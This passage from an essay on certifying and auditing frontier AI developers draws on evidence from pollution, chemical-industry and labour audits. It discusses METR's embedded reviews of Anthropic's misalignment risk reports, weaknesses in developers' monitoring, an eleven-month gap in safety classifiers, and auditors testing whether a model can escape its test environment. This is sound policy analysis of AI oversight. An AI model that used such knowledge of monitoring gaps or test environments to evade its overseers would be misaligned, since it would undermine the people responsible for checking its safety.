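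Still, some safeguards protect other people as well as the buyer. Making an agent harder to hijack protects both the customer's data and the people a criminal might have used the agent to defraud. Demand for AIUC-1 could therefore reduce some third-party harm as a side effect. Other safeguards don't benefit the buyer. A shop gains nothing from a model that refuses to help with dangerous biology, and a pharmaceutical company may be annoyed if the model also refuses legitimate questions.

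The argument's weakest claim is probably that buyers don't pay for harm to others, since injured people can sue them. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees paid over the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms. The major developers make an exception for intellectual-property claims, but not for injury, discrimination or fraud. If a company pays $200,000 a year for a model and loses a $5 million lawsuit to an injured outsider, it can recover at most $200,000 from the developer, which gives it a good reason to ask for evidence of safety before signing.

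Fear of lawsuits gives customers the most reason to demand certification when a victim can trace the harm to a particular customer. A rejected job applicant, for example, knows which employer rejected them. But if a criminal uses a general-purpose model to design an attack, the thousands of businesses that use the same model for accounting have done nothing wrong and have little reason to fear lawsuits from the victims. The developer might have reason to fear them, but that pressure comes from the courts rather than from its customers.

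Liability insurers could in principle take account of harm to outsiders, since general liability policies pay for injuries to other people. But the Verisk forms let insurers drop this cover when generative AI is involved. Insurers also have limited money at stake in the developers themselves. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It would reduce expected harm by $50 million a year but save insurers only $1.5 million, since they would pay at most $300 million of the damage. They would not insist on the safeguard if it cost $5 million, even though it would be worth having.

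If many of their clients relied on the same AI model, insurers might want the model itself tested. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, has warned that one developer's mistake could cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. But insurers can also protect themselves by excluding AI from their policies, which is cheaper than learning how to test a frontier model.

The record of cyber insurance is discouraging too. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found in 2025 that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security, and had enforced their requirements inconsistently. CSIS accepts this finding and blames the problem on insurers' lack of independent verification and shared incident data, which it wants governments to help provide. Better information might help, but an insurer that demands more than its rivals can still lose clients.

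Shipping is a more encouraging example, because nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers that have no insurance against spills, collisions and injuries. Tanker owners therefore have to cover harm to other people before they can unload, even if the oil's buyer doesn't care. But a frontier AI developer can sell access to its model over the internet without going through a similar checkpoint.

Concern for their reputation may lead developers to prevent some harms that lawsuits and insurance don't address. A hospital chain might drop a developer whose model had helped attackers shut down another hospital, because its patients and staff would object. But customers can react this way only after the damage is done, and only if they learn which model the attackers used. They seem less likely to pay more in advance for protection against a disaster that has never happened and would probably strike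 somebody else.

### Whether buyers can refuse an uncertified model

Customers who do want a safeguard against third-party harm still need enough bargaining power to get it. According to CSIS, large companies often report accepting contract terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because the practical alternative is to go without frontier AI. If a bank can't negotiate a better liability clause, it may not be able to demand a certificate either. A certificate might be easier to get, though, because an audit costs the developer a known amount, unlike unlimited liability.

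Whether the bank would refuse an uncertified model depends on its next-best option. Suppose the best model is uncertified and would save the bank $10 million a year, while a certified rival would save it $9 million. Refusing the best model would cost the bank $1 million a year, which it might accept if its directors worried about lawsuits. But if no leading model has a certificate and the best certified alternative would save only $3 million, refusing would cost $7 million a year, and few banks would pay that much for a safeguard that mainly protects other people.

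Buyers could gain bargaining power by acting together, as the carmakers did when they set common requirements for suppliers. If the fifty largest customers of a frontier developer all demanded the same certificate, the developer would risk far more revenue by refusing. But each customer would be tempted to quietly drop the demand and get the new model before its competitors, and competing companies that agree to boycott a supplier may break antitrust law.

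Buyers can put pressure on developers even when there are few developers to choose from. If three companies sell models of similar quality and one obtains a demanding certificate, customers can easily switch to that company, and the other two have to match the certificate or explain why they won't. Until one company obtains such a certificate, each can tell its customers that no competitor has one either.

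## How auditors examine a company, and who pays them

Customers who persuade a developer to seek a certificate still depend on an auditor, whom the developer will usually choose and pay. The auditor has to find out how the company really works from people who would like it to pass. The client has some influence over the result at every stage of the audit, mostly through legitimate means.

### From contract to withdrawal

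Suppose a company that builds AI agents wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for how it manages risk, and asks three certifiers for quotes. All three follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI. The company can still ask how many days each would spend on site and what other clients thought of its auditors. It may choose the most thorough certifier to impress a demanding customer, or the one that seems least likely to cause trouble.

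The company also proposes the scope of the audit. It might include the team that runs its customer-service agent but leave out its research group, which keeps worse records.

Auditors begin by reading the company's policies and checking that it is ready for a second visit. On that visit they interview staff, watch them work and sample records for evidence that they follow the policies. The company knows the dates, so it can tidy its files and suggest which engineers to interview. The auditors should choose their own samples, but even a random sample can miss violations. If the company changed its agent 400 times in a year and skipped the required risk review 20 times, an auditor who checks 25 changes at random has about a 27% chance of missing every skipped review.

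When auditors find a departure from the standard, they grade it as a major nonconformity if it casts doubt on whether the company's system works at all, and as a minor one otherwise. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must check that the client has repaired any major fault, but for a minor fault it only has to accept the client's plan. Clients may therefore dispute what the auditor finds. If two changes appear to have gone unreviewed, for example, the client may produce minutes showing that one was reviewed and argue that the other was an isolated slip.

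The client works out what caused the fault and proposes a repair. For example, it might stop engineers from publishing changes until a reviewer has approved them, or it might send them a reminder. If the certifier can't confirm within six months that a major fault has been repaired, it has to repeat the second visit.

Someone at the certifier who did not carry out the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate. The detailed report goes to the client, which normally controls who else may read it, so a bank that wants to know about the two unreviewed changes has to ask the client.

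The certificate lasts three years, and auditors return at least once a year. If the company stops meeting the standard or refuses a visit, the certifier can suspend the certificate, usually for no more than six months, and then withdraw it or narrow its scope. A certifier that withdraws a certificate loses the fees for future visits. The company can promise to fix the problems to gain time, or let the contract end and tell customers that it has changed its approach to assurance.

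### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when clients choose and pay their auditors comes from Indian factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state.

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996. Each plant hires and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and the regulator. A firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can bar firms that file false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so auditors were evidently not taking all the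 measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
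- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect it. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously, with 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself.

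Across all the pollutants, the regression results of Duflo and colleagues imply the following shares of readings within the legal limit:

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's reading | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Independent recheck | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both sets of rules, and each reported more pollution at the plants assigned to it than at the plants that had hired it. This suggests that the improvement was not simply due to more honest firms volunteering for the new scheme.

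The new rules also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under those rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. An honest report put them at the greatest risk of punishment, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten.

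Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't tell how much each one contributed, although other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy itself helped. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would keep winning business even with some rechecks. If nobody rechecked the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

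The researchers took these findings to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. The most important difference from voluntary certification is probably that a plant in Gujarat could not avoid an honest auditor by giving up audits, because the law required an audit and a plant that failed to submit one risked closure. An AI company that dislikes its assigned auditor can leave the scheme.

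*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. It similarly found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid them than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. The auditors were not assigned at random, so other differences between the factories may explain part of the pattern.

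The finding about repeat visits poses a problem for AI audits. An auditor who returns to the same developer may grow friendly with its staff or stop checking areas where no problems turned up last time. But an outsider may need months to learn how a frontier developer trains and monitors its models, and replacing the audit team every year would waste much of that knowledge.

### The Delve allegations

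Software companies often pay for help preparing for an audit, and the firm they hire may also introduce them to an auditor. In *Delve* (March 2026), an anonymous writer called deepdelver accused the start-up Delve of abusing this position. Delve sells software that automates the paperwork for SOC 2 reports and for certificates to ISO 27001, the information-security standard. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company allegedly fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved the results without proper testing. The anonymous writer also alleged that Delve hosted public web pages listing security measures its customers had never put in place.

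The evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of confidential draft reports. According to *The Delve Scandal*, an account by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports found that auditors' conclusions and test results had been written in advance. Auditors commonly reuse standard wording to describe a client's controls, but they should write test results only after testing. Some customers had paid only $6,000 to $15,000 for a package covering several standards, far less than established audit firms charge.

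Delve denied the allegations, saying that it provides software and templates and that independent auditors issue the final reports. It has since left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that backed it. Neither that departure nor the leak settles whether the reports were false.

If the allegations are true, the audit firms had a conflict of interest that rules about the client's payments would not cover. An audit firm that gets 200 customers a year from one software company can risk offending any single customer, but not the software company. Some customers may have believed they were buying a real audit, but IANS warns that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may still be liable for it.

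### AI Assurance Levels

Auditors of a frontier developer would need access to some of its most valuable secrets, and readers of the audit would need to know how much the developer let the auditors see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. Its contributors include academics and staff of METR, UL Solutions and AIUC, some of whom would get work from such audits.

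The proposed audits would verify what a developer claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would cover the whole company, including models that it uses only internally. Auditors might interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, training records, the allocation of computing power and the minutes of safety decisions. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

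The four levels differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. An AAL-1 audit lasts for a limited time and mainly concerns a particular system. To check a developer's claim that an unreleased model could not reach the internet during testing, an AAL-1 auditor might read the developer's description of the test environment and try to break out of that environment using an account the developer supplied. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.

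At AAL-2, the auditor gets more non-public information and looks at the company as a whole. It might read the network records, question the engineers who built the environment, and check whether another team was testing the same model on less secure machines. Brundage and colleagues think the leading developers should aim for this level soon.

AAL-3 auditors would rely even less on the company's word, and AAL-4 auditors would monitor the company continuously and be able to rule out any significant deception. In the example, they would need a way to know that nobody had altered the network records before the auditors received them. Neither level is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues want developers, governments and philanthropists to fund the research that could make them feasible.

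An audit can go out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. If the developer rebuilt its test network a week after the audit, the finding about internet access would expire.

To keep auditors independent, they recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that people wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that standard contract terms make it harder for developers to seek out a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that do not leave them dependent on the client, and for a non-profit body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation.

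Some of the Gujarat rules would be easy to apply to AI audits. Six developers could each pay $5 million a year into a fund that hired auditors at fixed rates. A second team could repeat a fifth of the first team's tests, provided the developer kept an unchanged copy of the model. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can do this work and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. But even a random choice among four qualified auditors would stop a developer from picking the most lenient one.

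### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has given outside evaluators some of the access that Brundage and colleagues describe. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture on more restrictive terms.

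METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories defined in advance, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. The two could disagree about this, because a category such as "training information" could cover both a training method that a competitor would want and the detail that explains why METR was worried.

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. METR took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment it carried out between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR therefore has no fee to lose by criticising Anthropic, though it could still lose its access, which is hard for an evaluator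 to replace.

OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if the finding concerned a model due for release the following week.

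Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the way examiners work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, lacks independence and holds no power that Anthropic couldn't take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that accountants with comparable ties would often have to withdraw from an audit.

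Gyges is right about power. A bank examiner's authority comes from the law, and a bank can't end the examination because it dislikes the results. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on its autumn assessment for eleven weeks, which is enough for a serious study but not enough to cover everything a large AI company does. The effect of the social ties is harder to judge. They could make METR gentler without anyone intending it, although METR has so far been willing to criticise Anthropic in public. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

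### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's criticisms concern the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about AI taking over research and development. It agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do the work. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, roughly as a client would correct a problem found by its auditor.

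Anthropic's next report, in August, was 186 pages long. In it, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", as a cybersecurity blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case in numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment.

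Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

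If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a more capable successor will need a different argument for its safety.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, without the access announced five days earlier. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

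In November METR published a much larger study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This time Anthropic redacted a good deal. METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

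Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence was removed but can't check whether it supports METR's conclusions. The terms for this study let Anthropic redact any non-public information, not just the limited categories it announced in October.

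METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. In the private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers without the private report could not have known how close the figure was to double.

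### Why this is not yet certification

Certification needs a standard that a company can pass or fail and a certificate that the certifier can revoke, and METR has neither. If Jurkovic and colleagues had concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models was high, they could have said so in their review, unless Anthropic had vetoed it. Customers or the government might then have reacted, but Anthropic would not have lost a certificate that its contracts depended on, and METR could not have required it to withdraw a model.

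Anthropic sets its own thresholds. Its August report lists updated ones for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic and METR can publish different opinions on that question, whereas a certifier would have to settle it before issuing or renewing a certificate.

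More access alone would not give auditors a standard for deciding whether a company passes. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a personal essay by a METR researcher, argues that developers' safety claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. The Gujarat engineers could settle an argument about a boiler by measuring its smoke against a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but two honest evaluators could read the same 186-page report and still disagree about whether a risk is "low".

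Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other developers could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could help decide what counts as safe, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. This is a good argument for detailed publication, and it makes Anthropic's November redactions more harmful than they might seem.

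Auditors could certify some narrower facts sooner. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. A standard could require a developer to run its classifiers on all the traffic they are meant to cover, test them every day, and report any failure to the certifier within 48 hours. An auditor with access to the system's records could check this without deciding whether the model was safe overall. An eleven-month gap would give the certifier clear grounds to suspend the certificate.

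## What voluntary certification has achieved in other industries

Several older industries have run voluntary schemes long enough for researchers to check members' conduct against public records. None of these researchers could assign companies to a scheme at random, as the Gujarat team did with auditors, so they have had to estimate what members would have done if they had not joined.

### Why members are hard to compare with other companies

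In a hypothetical group of 200 chemical plants, the 100 careful ones have one serious accident a year in total and the 100 careless ones have three. If only the careful plants join a scheme that does nothing, members will have a third as many accidents as non-members and the scheme will look very effective. If only the careless plants join, perhaps because they most need the good publicity, the same scheme will appear to triple the number of accidents.

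*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three problems with voluntary schemes. Bad performers may join to hide among good ones (adverse selection), members may adopt the rules on paper without following them (moral hazard), and companies may benefit from the industry's better reputation while leaving the effort to others (free riding).

Researchers can match each member with a non-member of similar size in the same business, but they can't match on things nobody recorded, such as how seriously a plant manager takes safety. They can also compare the same plant before and after it joined. This controls for any permanent difference between plants, but it reveals little if few plants joined or left during the study.

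A more ambitious method uses what economists call an instrument, something that makes a company more likely to join a scheme but has no other effect on the outcome. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper on the chemical industry. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining an environmental scheme becomes cheaper for the whole company. Dow's plant in Louisiana is then more likely to end up in the scheme, even without any pressure there. The method fails if Dow's engineers would copy New Jersey's cleaner process in Louisiana regardless of the scheme, because the resulting cut in pollution would be wrongly attributed to it.

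### Pollution under Responsible Care

The most closely studied scheme is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's main trade association created in October 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The association required all its members, about 180 companies by the late 1990s, to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

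The codes covered how a company ran its plants but set no limits on what those plants released. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without naming an amount. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could therefore comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed themselves, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox were writing.

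This early version of Responsible Care wasn't certification, but it is a useful baseline because the association added outside certifiers later.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Federal law requires plants that handle large amounts of listed toxic chemicals to report their emissions every year. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that estimate.

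In 1990, the companies in the scheme were dirtier than expected for their size and business. They then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company and plant with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this was a weak test because few had joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

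Members did get cleaner. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). But after 1990, the pace of improvement increased only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have drawn attention from campaigners and other outsiders to companies that hadn't joined.

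In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables to account for firms choosing whether to join, and estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase offset nearly four years of that decline.

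The estimate is reliable only if the instruments are valid. The Dow method can't work for a company with a single plant, so for the full sample Gamper-Rabindran and Finger relied partly on whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began. Companies that join trade associations early may differ from others in ways that also affect their pollution. Still, two studies using different methods found no evidence that the scheme reduced pollution.

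Membership in Responsible Care may have made pollution worse by taking some pressure off members. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned government inspections than non-members, and possibly gentler ones. These were safety inspections, so they can't directly explain the emissions. The scheme also seems to have done a good deal for the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after it began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to others.

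### Accidents at the same companies' plants

Responsible Care may have worked better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years and counts accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

According to a slide presentation of Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, members' plants had 1.59 such accidents a year per 100 plants and other plants had 1.12. But the main estimate, which corrects for self-selection, is that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69% of those that would otherwise have happened.

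An effect that large is hard to believe. The model behind it predicts that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the scheme, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. Members were bigger and in dirtier industries, so some gap is plausible, but probably not one that large. The result in the slides also passes only a lenient statistical test, which a useless scheme would pass by luck up to one time in ten. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members with similar non-members, they found a smaller reduction, of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still be worth having.

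They offer a sensible explanation for why the same companies improved their safety but not their pollution. Fewer accidents mean lower liability and insurance costs, and a company can prevent some accidents cheaply by getting managers to pay attention. The scheme encouraged this by making chief executives sign annual reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting toxic emissions usually requires new equipment, and because several of the chemicals were unregulated, a company that spent the money might get nothing back.

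Frontier AI developers have similarly mixed incentives. If a rival steals a developer's model, the developer suffers much of the loss, so a voluntary security code might work as the accident rules seem to have done. A code on safeguards that mainly protect other people would be more like the pollution rules.

The safety benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest the scheme helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

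### Adding outside certifiers

By the late 1990s, the association had good reason to doubt its members' own assessments. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy organisation, called 192 plants and asked nine questions about policies that the scheme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the group repeated its survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

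The association approved mandatory outside certification in June 2002. Members had to obtain a first certificate between 2005 and the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. Critics had been asking for an independent check for years. When the Duke Chronicle reported Lenox's findings in October 2002, a representative of the scheme replied that its new security programme already included third-party verification.

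Two studies tested whether certification helped by comparing how members and non-members changed after it began. For example, if members cut emissions by 20 tonnes per plant and non-members by 18 over the same years, certification could account for at most two tonnes of the members' cut. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. An early version of the emissions study suggested a reduction, which Li and colleagues cited in their 2014 draft, but the published article does not support that finding.

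Neither study proves that certification did nothing. Serious accidents are so rare that a modest improvement would be hard to detect. If 400 member plants average 1.5 accidents per 100 plants each year, they will have about 36 in six years. If certification prevented a fifth of those, there would be about seven fewer, but the total could easily vary by six through chance. This is less of a problem for emissions, which plants report every year.

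What the certifiers checked probably matters more. Members could choose between two management-system standards, so auditors examined how a plant organised its environmental work and had no emissions limit to enforce. Adding auditors apparently did not cut pollution in the American chemical industry, but better auditing did in Gujarat, where auditors could measure plants against a legal limit.

### ISO 14001 and ISO 9001

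The best evidence in favour of management-system certificates concerns ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined 3,709 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution, 151 of which held a certificate by December 2001. They used regulators' records to measure how long each facility was in breach of clean-air rules during 2000 and 2001.

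They estimate that certification reduced the time facilities spent in breach by 7.7 percentage points, which they put at about 25 days a year. Certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a raw difference of about one point. The rest of the estimated effect comes from correcting for self-selection, which implies that the certified facilities would have been in breach about 19% of the time without certification.

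Some evidence supports this correction. Facilities were more likely to seek certification if inspectors visited them often, or if they were in compliance some of the time rather than always or never. A plant manager in trouble with the regulator has an obvious reason to want a certificate. Potoski and Prakash also controlled for each facility's record in 1995 and 1996. But most of the result comes from the correction, and no statistical correction can fully account for differences that nobody recorded.

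The timing is another weakness. Some facilities may have received their certificates late in 2001, when most of the study period had passed. If so, the study partly measures what companies did to prepare for certification, or which companies were getting more organised. Potoski and Prakash acknowledge that certified facilities may also have belonged to other voluntary programmes that deserve some of the credit.

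ISO 14001 doesn't require a facility to show that its compliance has improved, only that it has a system and a commitment to improve. Potoski and Prakash think the system helps companies that break rules out of ignorance, and that the outside audit discourages those that would otherwise cut corners. They had no direct evidence for either explanation. They also say that ISO 14001 might not work if the law behind it were weaker. In their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, they report that members on average pollute less as well as complying better.

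This is hard to reconcile with the results from Responsible Care, since one of the two certificates its members could choose after 2005 was based on ISO 14001. The simplest explanation is that a plant can comply with the law by fixing its permit paperwork and maintaining its filters properly, without reducing its total emissions much. It's also possible that the ISO 14001 estimate is too high.

ISO 9001, the quality-management standard that spread through supply chains, has had clearer benefits for the companies that adopt it. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared adopters with similar non-adopters in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, adopters increased their sales, employment and average pay faster.

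Here too, something other than the certificate may explain a company's growth. A company often seeks ISO 9001 because it's about to win a large customer, whose orders would help it grow even if the quality system were useless. Matching can't remove that problem unless researchers know which companies were negotiating with large customers.

Injury rates at the adopters fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Quality management is meant to improve products rather than workplace safety, so it would be unfair to call this a failure.

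### TRUSTe's seals and the Ali Enterprises fire

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal, using another company's safety tests for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, which have more opportunities to misbehave.

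The signalling model predicts this result when a careless seller can pass almost as easily as a careful one. The seal did little for a site that already had a good name, but it could make a dubious site look somewhat more respectable. Edelman found that a competing seal from BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, was a mildly positive sign. In 2014 TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised.

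Edelman's comparison shows which sites bought the seal, but not whether a given site behaved better or worse afterward. A site can also respect its privacy policy and still send spam. Still, the finding about which sites bought the seal is what matters to a visitor deciding whether to trust one.

In August 2012, the Italian certifier RINA issued the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers fire safety. A local firm had carried out the inspection on RINA's behalf. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people. Many could not get out because the windows were barred and the exits were locked.

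A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, which an audit could not reasonably be expected to prevent. But barred windows and locked exits are about the easiest hazards for an inspector to look for. We can't judge from one case how often SA8000 certificates are wrong, because certified factories that don't have fires go unreported. The case does show that a certifier can certify a factory with obvious and deadly faults, and that the people whose lives depend on the certificate may be neither its buyers nor its intended readers.

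### How nuclear operators inspect one another

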